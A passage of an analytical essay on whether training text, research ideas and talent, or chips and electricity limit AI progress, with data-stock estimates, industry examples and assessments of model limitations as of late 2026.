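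The GPT-4.5 team's remarks are stronger evidence, because OpenAI usually argues that compute is the limit. In April 2025 OpenAI released a recorded conversation with team members, and *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, transcribes parts of it. One member says that OpenAI had mostly worked in "a compute-constrained environment" up to GPT-4, but that starting with GPT-4.5, "for some aspects of the data", it was "much more data bound". People who repeat this remark tend to leave out the words "for some aspects of the data". Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes, has a blunter line from the same conversation: "We're no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce." The chip shortage at GPT-4.5's launch doesn't contradict this, because it delayed serving the model, not training it.

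OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team tried to get more out of the text it had. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports the team's estimate that models need about 100,000 times as much data as people do to learn language. The team expected to narrow the gap by "stacking data efficiency wins: 10% here, 20% there". Five gains of 15% multiply to a factor of two (1.15⁵ ≈ 2), so a lab whose need for text doubles every year would have to find about five such gains a year to avoid needing more text.

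### Counting the text

Researchers at Epoch AI made the standard estimate of how much text there is. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, start with the pages in Google's index, of which there are about 250 billion. An average page has around 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

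All of these inputs are uncertain, so the estimate comes from simulations over their plausible ranges. The median was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of the spread comes from the number of pages, which could be between 100 billion and 1.2 trillion.

Developers throw most of this text away. They remove duplicates, because the same passages turn up on many pages, and then filter out text that is badly written or empty. Villalobos and colleagues estimated, based on two earlier experiments, that 10% to 40% of web text is usable once the duplicates are gone. In one experiment, a 5-trillion-token dataset built from web pages beat hand-picked collections of text, and its quality filters removed only about 30%. In the other, the best results came from keeping a tenth of the original pages.

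A developer can also train on the same text several times. The study they relied on put the most that anyone could gain from this at between 3 and 15 times the original data. They cut the upper figure to 5, because nobody repeats text often enough in practice to get near 15. Taking 20% for quality and a factor of 3 for repetition,

510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 300 trillion tokens.

That matches their published estimate of the "effective stock", which has a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. The chart in their paper shows a slightly higher figure, about 400 trillion. At these midpoints, only about 100 trillion tokens are distinct text, and the other 200 trillion are an allowance for training on the same text more than once.

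The estimate leaves out several large stocks, which are harder to use.

| Stock | Size in tokens, before any filtering | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | None; the estimate starts here |
| Whole web, including closed platforms and private messages | 3,100 trillion | Privacy, and rival companies each hold a part |
| Images | 300 trillion | Unclear how much they teach a language model |
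| Video | 1,350 trillion | The same |

Even if one lab could get all the private text, the shortage would come only about a year and a half later, because demand grows so fast. Paying people to write more would hardly help either. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

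### When the text runs out

The training sets of notable language models grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2010 and 2024, while the stock of web text grows by 0% to 10% a year. From these rates, Villalobos and colleagues expected the largest training run to use the whole effective stock in 2028, with an 80% chance of this happening between 2026 and 2032.

The Chinchilla rule gives nearly the same date. If compute grows fourfold a year, the need for data grows with its square root and doubles. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. A lab starting from there needs 30 trillion after one year, 60 trillion after two and 240 trillion after four, and it reaches 300 trillion after

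log₂(300 ÷ 15) ≈ 4.3 years,

in the second half of 2028. At the fivefold growth in compute that Epoch AI has measured since 2020, it takes 3.7 years.

The forecast has changed before. In 2022 the same group predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could be as useful as books and scientific papers, which made the stock of good text about five times larger. They also found that repeating text did little harm, which multiplied the stock by another two to five. Little of this increase came from new writing. The amount of usable text depends partly on what researchers know how to do with it, so it could grow again.

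O'Brien (2024) covered the newer forecast for the Associated Press in *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data*, with a headline that used the forecast's earliest year, 2026. That year is nearly over, and no developer is known to have come close to using all the available text. The forecast's trend, 2.4-fold annual growth from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, would have given 58 trillion by 2026. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained the larger of its April 2026 models, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens and the smaller, V4-Flash, on 32 trillion, according to The Decoder. Alibaba had already used 36 trillion for Qwen3 a year earlier.

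It's hard to know what to make of this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the size of their datasets and may be using much more. Developers might have run short of text worth adding, or they might have found better uses for their compute. The date depends heavily on whether the slower growth continues. Starting from DeepSeek's 33 trillion:

| Yearly growth in training sets | Reaches 100 trillion (distinct text) | Reaches 300 trillion (with repetition) |
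|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold, the pace from Llama 3 to DeepSeek-V4 | early 2029 | late 2031 |
| 2-fold, if compute grows fourfold | late 2027 | mid-2029 |
| 2.4-fold, the trend up to 2024 | mid-2027 | late 2028 |

The first column of dates is probably more useful, because it shows when a lab would have to start relying on repetition or on text written by models. The figures are also less precise than they look, since token length varies between models. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report for a Korean-focused model, counts 12.5 trillion tokens of training text by its own method and estimates that other developers' methods would count more than 15 trillion.

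Some researchers write as if the shortage were already here. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, define the available data ratio as the text a developer has divided by the text the Chinchilla rule calls for. Below 1, pretraining is "data-bound". They take 10% as realistic for the frontier, on the grounds that the next generation will need 100 times the compute and so 10 times the data. But that only gives 10% if today's models already use all the text there is, and they don't. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's overview is Grok 4, by xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even if all of that had been pretraining, the rule would call for

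√(5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 0.3) ≈ 41 trillion tokens,

well under half of the distinct text available. A run 100 times larger would need about 410 trillion, so Yu and Xiong's ratio would be about 25% counting only distinct text and 75% with the allowance for repetition. That is still a shortage, but a later and milder one than they assume.

### Smaller models use up text faster

"Overtraining", which usually means training on more than 20 tokens per parameter, uses up the stock of text sooner. For the same compute, multiplying the tokens per parameter by some factor multiplies the text needed by the square root of that factor. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that overtraining by a factor of 5 would use up the stock by 2027, and a factor of 100 would do so by 2025.

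DeepSeek's larger model is a good example. NVIDIA (2026) lists 49 billion active parameters for V4-Pro, so it trained on about 670 tokens for each, and pretraining took roughly

6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (3.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP.

Under the 20-to-1 rule, DeepSeek would have used that compute to train on about 6 trillion tokens. It used nearly six times as many, an increase that would take two and a half years if data needs doubled annually. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the best ratio of training tokens to active parameters is higher than 20 for mixture-of-experts models like this one.

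This also counts against the idea that text is already scarce. A lab short of text would train a larger model on less of it. DeepSeek instead trained a smaller model on more text, presumably because the extra text cost less than running a larger model for its customers.

If text does run short, labs can go back to making models bigger. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that with the dataset stuck at 300 trillion tokens, this could still deliver gains worth up to 100 times more compute before progress levelled off. DeepSeek's two models, trained on almost the same amount of text, give some idea of how this works. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the lab's technical report, finds that the larger one does much better on tests of knowledge, and attributes this to larger models retaining more of their pretraining data.

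The 100-fold figure may be too generous. It comes from the Chinchilla formula, in which a shortage of text harms a large model no more than a small one. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on between 100 million and 400 million distinct tokens, and found that having less text did more harm to larger models. Their largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters, so nobody knows how big the effect is in frontier models.

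The first sign of a text shortage would therefore be larger models that cost more to run, when labs are already short of chips for inference. Progress would get more expensive for some years before it stopped.

### Text that developers may not use

Website owners can ask AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away, and many started doing so after ChatGPT came out. Benzinga cites a study by the Data Provenance Initiative, which found that between 2023 and 2024 owners had closed off 25% of high-quality sources to AI companies. Such blocks don't remove copies that companies have already made, so they mainly affect newer text and newer companies. But newer companies can use text that others have collected. About 70% of the *Motif 3* training text came from collections that Nvidia had released publicly, so a small developer can get nearly 9 trillion tokens without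 crawling anything.

Large publishers can sue AI companies for using their text or license it to them. OpenAI has licensed text from Stack Overflow, The Atlantic, Time and Vox Media, among others. Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that copyright was unlikely to reduce the total volume of training text by much, partly because individual writers would struggle to prove that a company had used their work. It expected a bigger effect on books and reputable news, which are a small part of the total but some of the best text.

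In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 titles, to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In June the judge, William Alsup, had ruled that training a model on books and scanning purchased printed books were both fair use under US copyright law. But he did not extend that ruling to the pirated copies Anthropic had kept in a permanent library, and the authors were taking that claim to trial when the company settled.

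The settlement ended the authors' claims over past use of the listed books. It gave Anthropic no licence for future training and didn't cover its models' outputs. Because the case ended before any appeal, other judges are free to disagree with Alsup on fair use.

If a book averages 100,000 tokens, those titles total 50 billion tokens, or about 0.3% of a 15-trillion-token dataset. Anthropic paid more for them than a third of what it spent on training models in 2025. It paid that much because the books were pirated, so the sum doesn't show what text normally costs. If Alsup's view prevails, a developer can buy a second-hand copy and scan it for a few dollars, and the supply of published books will depend mostly on money and effort.

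### The disappointing runs

By the time Sutskever spoke, the press was already reporting that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were getting less than they had hoped from larger pretraining runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls headlines that autumn declaring scaling dead, and says many people saw the release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as confirmation. OpenAI charged 15 times as much per input token as it did for GPT-4o, and 10 times as much per output token, so the model had to be much better to be worth the price. But a member of the team that built it said in the April conversation that people had liked it "much more than we thought".

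Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) blamed enormous costs, a dwindling supply of good data and diminishing returns. The last two are easy to confuse. Sutskever argues that labs can't get much more text, while the rival explanation, diminishing returns, is that they wouldn't gain much from more text even if they could get it.

The Chinchilla formula supports the rival explanation. The part of a model's error that depends on data falls in proportion to tokens^−0.28, so doubling the training text cuts that part by about 18%. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that part is already under 5% of the total error. Going to 30 trillion tokens would therefore double the training cost but lower the total error by less than 1%. That is a poor return, even though a reduction that small can still bring noticeable improvements. The GPT-4.5 team credited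 the model's better common sense and feel for context to a similarly small drop in error.

According to Deciphr AI's notes, one of the team also explained the slow returns by saying that the concepts worth learning are "sort of sparse in the data of the world" and follow a power law. Common knowledge is everywhere, but an unusual proof technique or a rare disease appears on only a handful of pages. When a developer doubles the amount of web text, nearly all of the new text repeats what the model already knows. Another speaker said there was "a ceiling to how deep of an insight" current models could gain from data, however much text they had.

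Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models, similarly said in late 2024 that each improvement from making models bigger took exponentially more effort. Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's smaller training run to the better returns on post-training, an explanation that also doesn't depend on a shortage of text.

"Peak data" is a weak explanation for what went wrong in 2024 and 2025, because the web had several times more usable text than any known model had trained on. Labs were short of text from which a large model could learn something new.

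### Work that nobody wrote down

*The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an essay on why models are good at some tasks and poor at others, makes the case for data in this newer form. Early models were good at recipes, gift ideas and news summaries because the web is full of them, but they were bad at programming until developers began to train them on code in earnest. According to the essay, programmers have 28 million public repositories and make more than a billion recorded changes to them a year. These records contain the finished programs, the mistakes made along the way, the corrections and often arguments about whether the corrections were good.

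Few other professions leave anything like this. A scientific paper presents the experiment that worked. It leaves out the failed attempts, how the researchers worked out what was wrong with the equipment, and the conversation in which a colleague talked them out of a bad idea. Training a model on every published paper would still expose it to very little of how scientists spend their days. Long tasks have the same problem. The web may have a consultant's final report, but it won't have the weeks of notes, dead ends and changes of plan that led to it.

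The essay goes too far when it says that with superhuman data "we would train superhuman models by now", as if a model could only be as good as its examples. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, outplayed human experts after training entirely on games against itself. A model can generate its own practice material where a computer can check the answer, which is why labs now want reinforcement learning environments as well as records. The argument is stronger for fields like medicine or laboratory science, where checking an answer can mean running an experiment.

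Villalobos and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that labs spent far more on compute than on data, and said they would expect this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. That doesn't seem to have happened. Anthropic's compute cost about $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than six times its entire settlement with the authors. Labs don't publish what they pay for expert work, so the comparison is incomplete, but a reversal that large would be hard to hide.

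Bob McGrew, who used to run research at OpenAI, doubts that private records will stay valuable for long. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he argues that much of this data is just the product of work, such as phoning customers, running surveys and writing case studies, which a company can now have AI redo instead of buying the results. That seems right for a survey but less convincing for ten years of follow-up on cancer patients, which would take another ten years to collect however good the model was.

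## The case that ideas and researchers are the limit

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a lab with plenty of text and chips would still not get what it wanted by adding more of both (*Ilya Sutskever*). This was a broader argument than the one he had made a year earlier, when he told a conference that the supply of text had peaked.

In Sutskever's account, AI researchers spent 2012 to 2020 trying out different ideas. From about 2020 they had a recipe, which was to train bigger networks on more text with more compute. Companies could count on this to produce better models, and managers loved it because it was a low-risk way to spend money. Research is harder to fund because nobody can promise that a team will have a good idea by a given date. Sutskever thinks scaling has now gone so far that the field is back in an "age of research", "just with big computers".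 He agrees that 100 times the scale would make a difference, but he doesn't believe it would transform everything.

### What more training would not fix

Sutskever starts by asking why models in 2025 did very well on hard tests but seemed to have far less economic impact than their scores suggested, and why they made mistakes that no competent person would make. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model fixes it but introduces another. When the user points out the new bug, the model brings back the original one, and this cycle can keep repeating.

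One of his explanations is that labs train for the tests. Pretraining uses all the text there is, but in reinforcement learning a team has to choose which practice tasks to build, and a team that wants good scores on release day will tend to build tasks that resemble the tests. The argument depends on his other claim, that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", so practice in one area does little for their performance elsewhere. Without that limitation, labs could easily fix the problem by building different tasks.

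Sutskever compares two students who take up competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel, like most people, expects the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every programming problem ever set and then generate more.

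If he is right, a lab that continues with the same training has a very long list of skills to teach its model. Each time the lab finds something the model does badly, it builds practice tasks for that skill, and the model improves at little else. More chips let the lab work through the list faster, but the list covers most of what people do for a living, and nobody knows how to score attempts at some of that work.

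People seem to manage without such a list. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, with no one scoring every turn of the wheel. Sutskever accepts that evolution may partly explain this, because our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, and people may be born with a big head start in those skills. But people also learn algebra and Python quickly, which our ancestors didn't need. He concludes that people have a better way of learning, and that a machine could have one too.

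This argument relies on analogy and has gaps. Sutskever gives no measurement of how badly models generalise. He says he has opinions about the missing principle but that circumstances make it hard to discuss them, so outsiders can't judge them. He also concedes that human neurons may do more computing than people think, in which case part of what models lack would be compute.

Sutskever softened his claim within days. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he wrote on X that current methods would keep bringing improvements and wouldn't stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. This version is much harder to test because it is compatible with years of steady progress. He also forecast that a system that learns as well as a person would take 5 to 20 years, so it will be some time before anyone can show that he was wrong.

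The gap he observed between models' test scores and their economic impact has already narrowed. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic took in nearly four times as much as in the whole of 2025. His claim about generalisation could still be right, since a lab might earn that money by training its models for one valuable job after another.

### How much compute a new idea needs

Sutskever says that in the 1990s people had good ideas but computers too small to show convincingly that they worked. He thinks ideas are now scarcer than computing power, and says there are "more companies than ideas". Two major advances used little computing power by today's standards. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, ran on two graphics chips. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 chips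 in any experiment, which he guesses would be about two of today's.

Patel objected that people adopted the transformer over the years after 2017, because it kept working as they tried it at larger and larger scales. He argued that a lab with 50 ideas and modest compute therefore can't tell which one is the next transformer. Sutskever agreed about the history but replied that his company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), had more compute for research than people assume, because the big labs use so much of theirs for customers and product features.

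The spending figures count against Sutskever's argument. SSI had raised $3 billion, while OpenAI spent about $8 billion on research and development compute in 2025. Even if SSI spent all its money on chips over three years, it would have $1 billion a year, and OpenAI's 2025 spending could fund eight research efforts of that size. Sutskever does say that the big labs divide their research in roughly this way. But some methods help only at a large scale, so a small lab might test one, see no benefit and discard it.

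According to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026), SSI announced an investment from Nvidia in July 2026 that would let it increase its compute tenfold in a year, and said its research was now "worth scaling". That fits Sutskever's distinction between proving an idea, which he thinks takes little compute, and building the best system with it, which he has always said takes more. But a company that had simply run short of compute would say the same. By late August SSI had raised $7 billion, and its first product was still only anticipated in Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

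### What the AI Security Institute found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied the same question more systematically. In *Understanding AI Trajectories*, Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues assessed the obstacles between the AI systems of September 2025 and systems that could automate most cognitive labour. They reviewed the literature, interviewed experts inside and outside AISI, and held a workshop with its research staff.

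*Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025) summarizes an interview study by AISI. The interviewees were mostly people who expect that scaling up language models will be enough, and AISI warns that the results don't cover the full range of expert opinion. Most of them called current models' lack of original scientific insight a major shortcoming, even though people with that view might be expected to play down the need for new ideas. Some also thought that fully general AI would be impossible without "continual learning", in which a model keeps learning from experience after its release.

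The summary describes six kinds of limitation:

| Limitation | State of things in 2025 | Possible sign of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that are hard to check | Models did worse outside fields like mathematics and coding | Winning an essay prize or another contest with human judges |
| Long tasks | People were still ahead on tasks of more than a few hours | Longer tasks completed on benchmarks |
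| Messy surroundings | A Claude model put in charge of a vending machine made no profit | Better results in field tests |
| Reliability | Models stated false things confidently, and small errors added up | Lower scores on tests of hallucination |
| Adaptability | Models had no natural way to learn on the job | Models that update their own parameters in real use |
| Original insight | AI-written papers recycled existing ideas | Papers accepted by top journals |

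Heitmann and colleagues credit much of the progress up to then to more compute for training and running models, and they expect that to continue. They are uncertain how much future progress will need fundamental research instead. The answer may well differ from row to row. A lab with enough chips and suitable tasks can train a model on longer tasks using its existing methods. It is less clear what a lab would need more of to make a model learn on the job.

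### The price of a researcher

Meta's reported pay offers in 2025 suggest that it saw AI talent as scarce. In June, Sam Altman said on his brother's podcast that Meta was offering OpenAI staff "$100 million signing bonuses" and more than that in yearly pay (Fortune, 2025). He said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman says Meta is dangling $100 million signing bonuses*.

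Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was "being dishonest" (Shibu, 2025, *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*). A researcher who had moved to Meta also denied the signing bonuses (Bort and Temkin, 2025, *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers*). But Bosworth acknowledged that a few new hires had received offers of $100 million in total compensation (*Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*). WIRED reported top offers of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first, and counted at least ten such offers to OpenAI staff (quoted in Siegler, *Meta's 'Godfather' Offer*). A Meta spokesman called those figures exaggerated.

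Altman was probably wrong about the form of the money but roughly right about the amount. He was also wrong that OpenAI could keep everyone. *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for 'superintelligence' effort* (Sternlicht, 2025) reports that several OpenAI researchers had left for Meta by the end of June. Ruoming Pang, the head of Apple's foundation models team, left for a package reportedly worth $200 million over several years, more than Apple pays anyone but its chief executive.

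Meta put its new hires in Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Mark Zuckerberg announced to staff on 1 July. Particle News counts at least 11 senior researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them. Meta also invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to help lead the group. OpenAI responded by reviewing researchers' pay across the company. Rivals then hired key people away from Meta and from each other, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

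Other researchers left to start their own labs. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines. Sutskever told Patel that Meta had tried to buy SSI while SSI was raising money at a valuation of $32 billion. He refused, but his co-founder went to Meta. SSI had nothing to sell, so its investors were mostly paying for ideas that a few people might have.

#### Pay against compute

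Even these sums are small next to the compute bills. An offer of $300 million over four years comes to $75 million a year, over four times the median pay of chief executives at S&P companies, which was $17.1 million according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Ten people on those terms would cost $750 million a year. OpenAI spent that much on research and development compute about every five weeks in 2025.

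A whole payroll is a different matter. Fortune puts median pay for research scientists at Meta at around $400,000, before stock and bonuses that can double or triple it. OpenAI doesn't publish its research payroll, but suppose it paid 3,000 people, roughly its entire staff in mid-2025, at the top of that range:

3,000 × $1.2 million = $3.6 billion.

That would be a little under half of its spending on research and development compute for the year, and less than a quarter of its spending on all compute. Pay was therefore a large cost, but probably a smaller one than compute.

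The pay of the top few researchers shows that somebody rich thought them very hard to replace. It is weaker evidence that researchers in general were scarce. If they had been, ordinary pay should have risen sharply too, and Bosworth said the premium was for a small number of leadership roles. Compute also explains some of the high pay, because a lab with more chips should pay more for the person who decides how to use them. Someone who makes an $8 billion research budget 1% more productive is worth $80 million a year, and was worth far less when the budget was a tenth of the size.

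New hires also know how their old employer's experiments turned out. A lab that spends billions on experiments learns which ideas fail, and a rival that hires the people who ran them can avoid repeating many of the failures. Some of Meta's $75 million a year therefore paid for knowledge that OpenAI had used its own compute to gain.

This hiring did not increase the total number of researchers. When someone moves from OpenAI to Meta, Meta gains roughly what OpenAI loses, and the field speeds up only if that person does better work in the new job.

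### Meta's second attempt

Meta is a useful case because it had the money and the chips both before and after its hiring in the summer of 2025. If talent is what matters and money can buy it, Meta's models should have improved sharply afterward.

Meta did badly before the hiring. It released Llama 4 in April 2025, and the reception turned negative within days. Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The version it released was different and ranked far lower. Even Behemoth, the largest model in the family, didn't clearly beat its rivals.

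The new group's models, called Muse, began to appear in the spring of 2026. By 2 September Meta was on its fourth in five months, Muse Spark 1.3. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) reports that only two Claude models ranked higher on a widely used benchmark index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, although the top version was available only to Meta's partners. Meta said it had caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI (Wheatley, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). In October it released Muse Wonder Full, which scored 56 on the same index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 (Chen, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, 2026). Scores from different months aren't directly comparable, apparently because the tests change, so the rankings are more informative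 than the numbers.

Meta's cheaper models are competitive too. Meta presented Muse Ember in November in *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026). It matches Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Meta's open model, Muse Spark Open, does less well. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) calls it the strongest American open-weight model by some margin, but still behind the best Chinese ones, whose developers have far fewer chips.

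That is a big recovery in about 14 months, and the simplest explanation is the people. But Meta changed a lot at once. It put new leaders in charge, stopped releasing its best models openly and bought a large stake in a supplier of training data, so the result also fits the view that data is the bottleneck. The new models probably also used more compute than Llama 4 did. And the methods for training reasoning models were far better known in 2026 than in early 2025, so Meta's old team might have closed some of the gap on its own.

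The case suggests that a rich company can fix a shortage of talent in a year or so, which is less time than it takes to connect a large new site to the grid.

### xAI and its chips

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, comes closer to a test of chips and money. It started in 2023, years behind its rivals, and made up for this by building at great speed. It had the first part of Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, running in 122 days in 2024 with 100,000 H100 chips. Its Grok 4, released in 2025, is the largest known training run in Epoch AI's overview.

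This got xAI very close to the front. In August 2026 Grok 4.6 tied with Claude Opus 5 for first place on an index of tasks for software agents, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026). But xAI had slipped back by September, when Musk rated the next model, Grok 4.7, as level with Opus 5.0 but not 5.1, and hoped that Grok 4.9 would match the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, as IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) reports. Grok 4.8 would come between the two, with 2.5 trillion parameters and entirely new training software.

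On 10 November, before Grok 4.8 was released, Musk admitted that it was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece. He also predicted that Grok 5 could overtake Opus 5.5 within months (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026). Musk had made a similar concession in October, when he wrote that SpaceX, which owns xAI, "will use the best back end model for any given task" and named Opus 5.5 as one of those models (The Stochastic Parrot, *Grok Bot and Claude*, 2026).

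Musk has long been optimistic about his own products, so his admission that one of them is worse than a competitor's is fairly credible. xAI's decision to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic is stronger evidence. The chips there were evidently worth more running Anthropic's models than running Grok, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that chips alone determine who has the best model.

The comparison isn't a clean test either, because the two labs differ in too many ways for anyone to say what the last few points on a benchmark came from. Anthropic had more paying customers than it could serve, so the lease may be better evidence of customer demand than of what its researchers contributed. Anthropic also had many chips. xAI began with experienced people from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, rewrote its training software in the middle of the race, and became part of a rocket company in February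 2026. Still, chips and money took xAI from nothing to within a few months of the frontier in about three years, despite a lack of original ideas.

### Ideas spread

xAI could do this because most of what a lab needs to know gets out. Researchers publish papers, change jobs and study each other's products. OpenAI showed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released one close to it four months later. Sutskever himself describes the industry this way: one company makes an advance, and the others scramble until they have something similar. He adds that rivals won't need to know how a new method works to benefit from it. Once they see that something different is possible, they know where to look.

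If this is right, a lack of ideas rarely limits a single lab for long, because the lab can wait, copy or hire. It can still limit the whole field, since somebody has to have the idea first. Sutskever's complaint that there are more companies than ideas is about the field, so it doesn't conflict with the experience of an OpenAI engineer who has a folder full of ideas and no chips to test them on.

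Copying may be part of why new ideas are scarce. A company that spends $1 billion on an unusual approach bears the whole loss if it fails and gets perhaps a year's lead if it works. Spending the same money on a larger version of a known recipe is safer. The labs have responded by publishing less, and Sutskever's own silence is an example. That slows copying, but several labs then pay for the same failed experiments.

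Adding researchers might not help much if they all think alike. In a discussion of AI systems doing research, Patel asked Sutskever what a lab would gain from a million copies of him. Sutskever expected diminishing returns because "you want people who think differently".

If the field ran out of ideas, all the leading labs would slow down at about the same time, whatever they spent. Sutskever expects something like this. He thinks current methods will go "some distance" and then "peter out", but there was no sign of such a slowdown in 2026.

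### The 2025 limitations in December 2026

In at least one field, AI has clearly overcome one of the limitations AISI identified, that it recycles existing ideas. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how well computers can find approximate answers to hard optimisation problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

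Long tasks have gone roughly as expected. AISI cited a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the length of software task a model can complete doubles about every seven months. Starting from three hours in September 2025, that gives

3 hours × 2^(15/7) ≈ 13 hours

by December 2026. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the trend has held or done slightly better.

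AI models have improved less at work that is messy or hard to check. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work, with the results graded by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the important findings. AISI's experts had made similar complaints about a year earlier.

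Hallucination is still common, at least in small models. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. The rate is 17.4% for Meta's Muse Ember and about twice that for Claude Haiku 5.5. Muse Ember does better mostly because it declines to answer 64% of the questions. A developer can get that result without a scientific breakthrough by rewarding a model for admitting ignorance, but users may not want a model that declines most of their questions.

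Adaptability is the hardest to judge. Models can now take in very long inputs, so a company can give a model its manuals and past correspondence before each job. This covers some of what a new employee learns in the first month. But the model's parameters stay the same, so it has to read everything again the next day.

It is hard to tell from outside how much of this needed new ideas, because the labs keep their methods secret. The biggest gains came in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer and labs were already using reinforcement learning in 2025. That looks more like labs scaling up and improving a known method than finding a new way of learning, and the method went much further than someone who took "age of research" literally would have expected. The results also fit the comparison with the two students well. Models that had practised mathematics on an enormous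 scale could settle famous conjectures, but models of the same generation couldn't do an analyst's job to the standard of the analysts grading them.

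## The case that chip supply, electricity and construction are the limit

A lab can have money, data and good researchers but nowhere to plug in its chips. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, described this problem on the BG2 podcast in autumn 2025. The host, Brad Gerstner, asked Nadella and Sam Altman whether they agreed with the head of Nvidia that there was no chance of a surplus of computing power for two or three years, according to Techzine's *Satya Nadella*. Nadella replied that his biggest problem was power, and finishing buildings fast enough close to it. TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* quotes him describing "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" because he lacked "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power and cooling.

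"A bunch" could mean a few weeks' or many months' worth of deliveries. The admission is still fairly credible, because idle chips embarrass a company that has just paid for them. Altman had made a similar point on 17 October, when he called energy the binding constraint, according to the summary of the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

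Both men had plenty of willing investors. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made $413 billion in capital investments in 2025, 84% more than the year before, with $600 billion to $700 billion projected for 2026. But a large building usually takes one to three years to build, compared with about half a year for a large order of chips to arrive. Microsoft had to start building in 2023 or 2024 to house the chips that arrived in autumn 2025.

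### From the chip factory to the power line

The lead times below come mostly from two Epoch AI studies, from 2024 and 2025. The lead times overlap, so a company that orders everything at once waits only for the slowest item.

| Stage | Typical lead time | State of supply |
|---|---|---|
| Chip fabrication | 2 years to upgrade a factory, 4 to 5 to build one | Demand exceeded supply in November 2026 |
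| Advanced packaging | Slow to expand; needs equipment from many suppliers | TSMC planned growth of 60% a year through 2026 |
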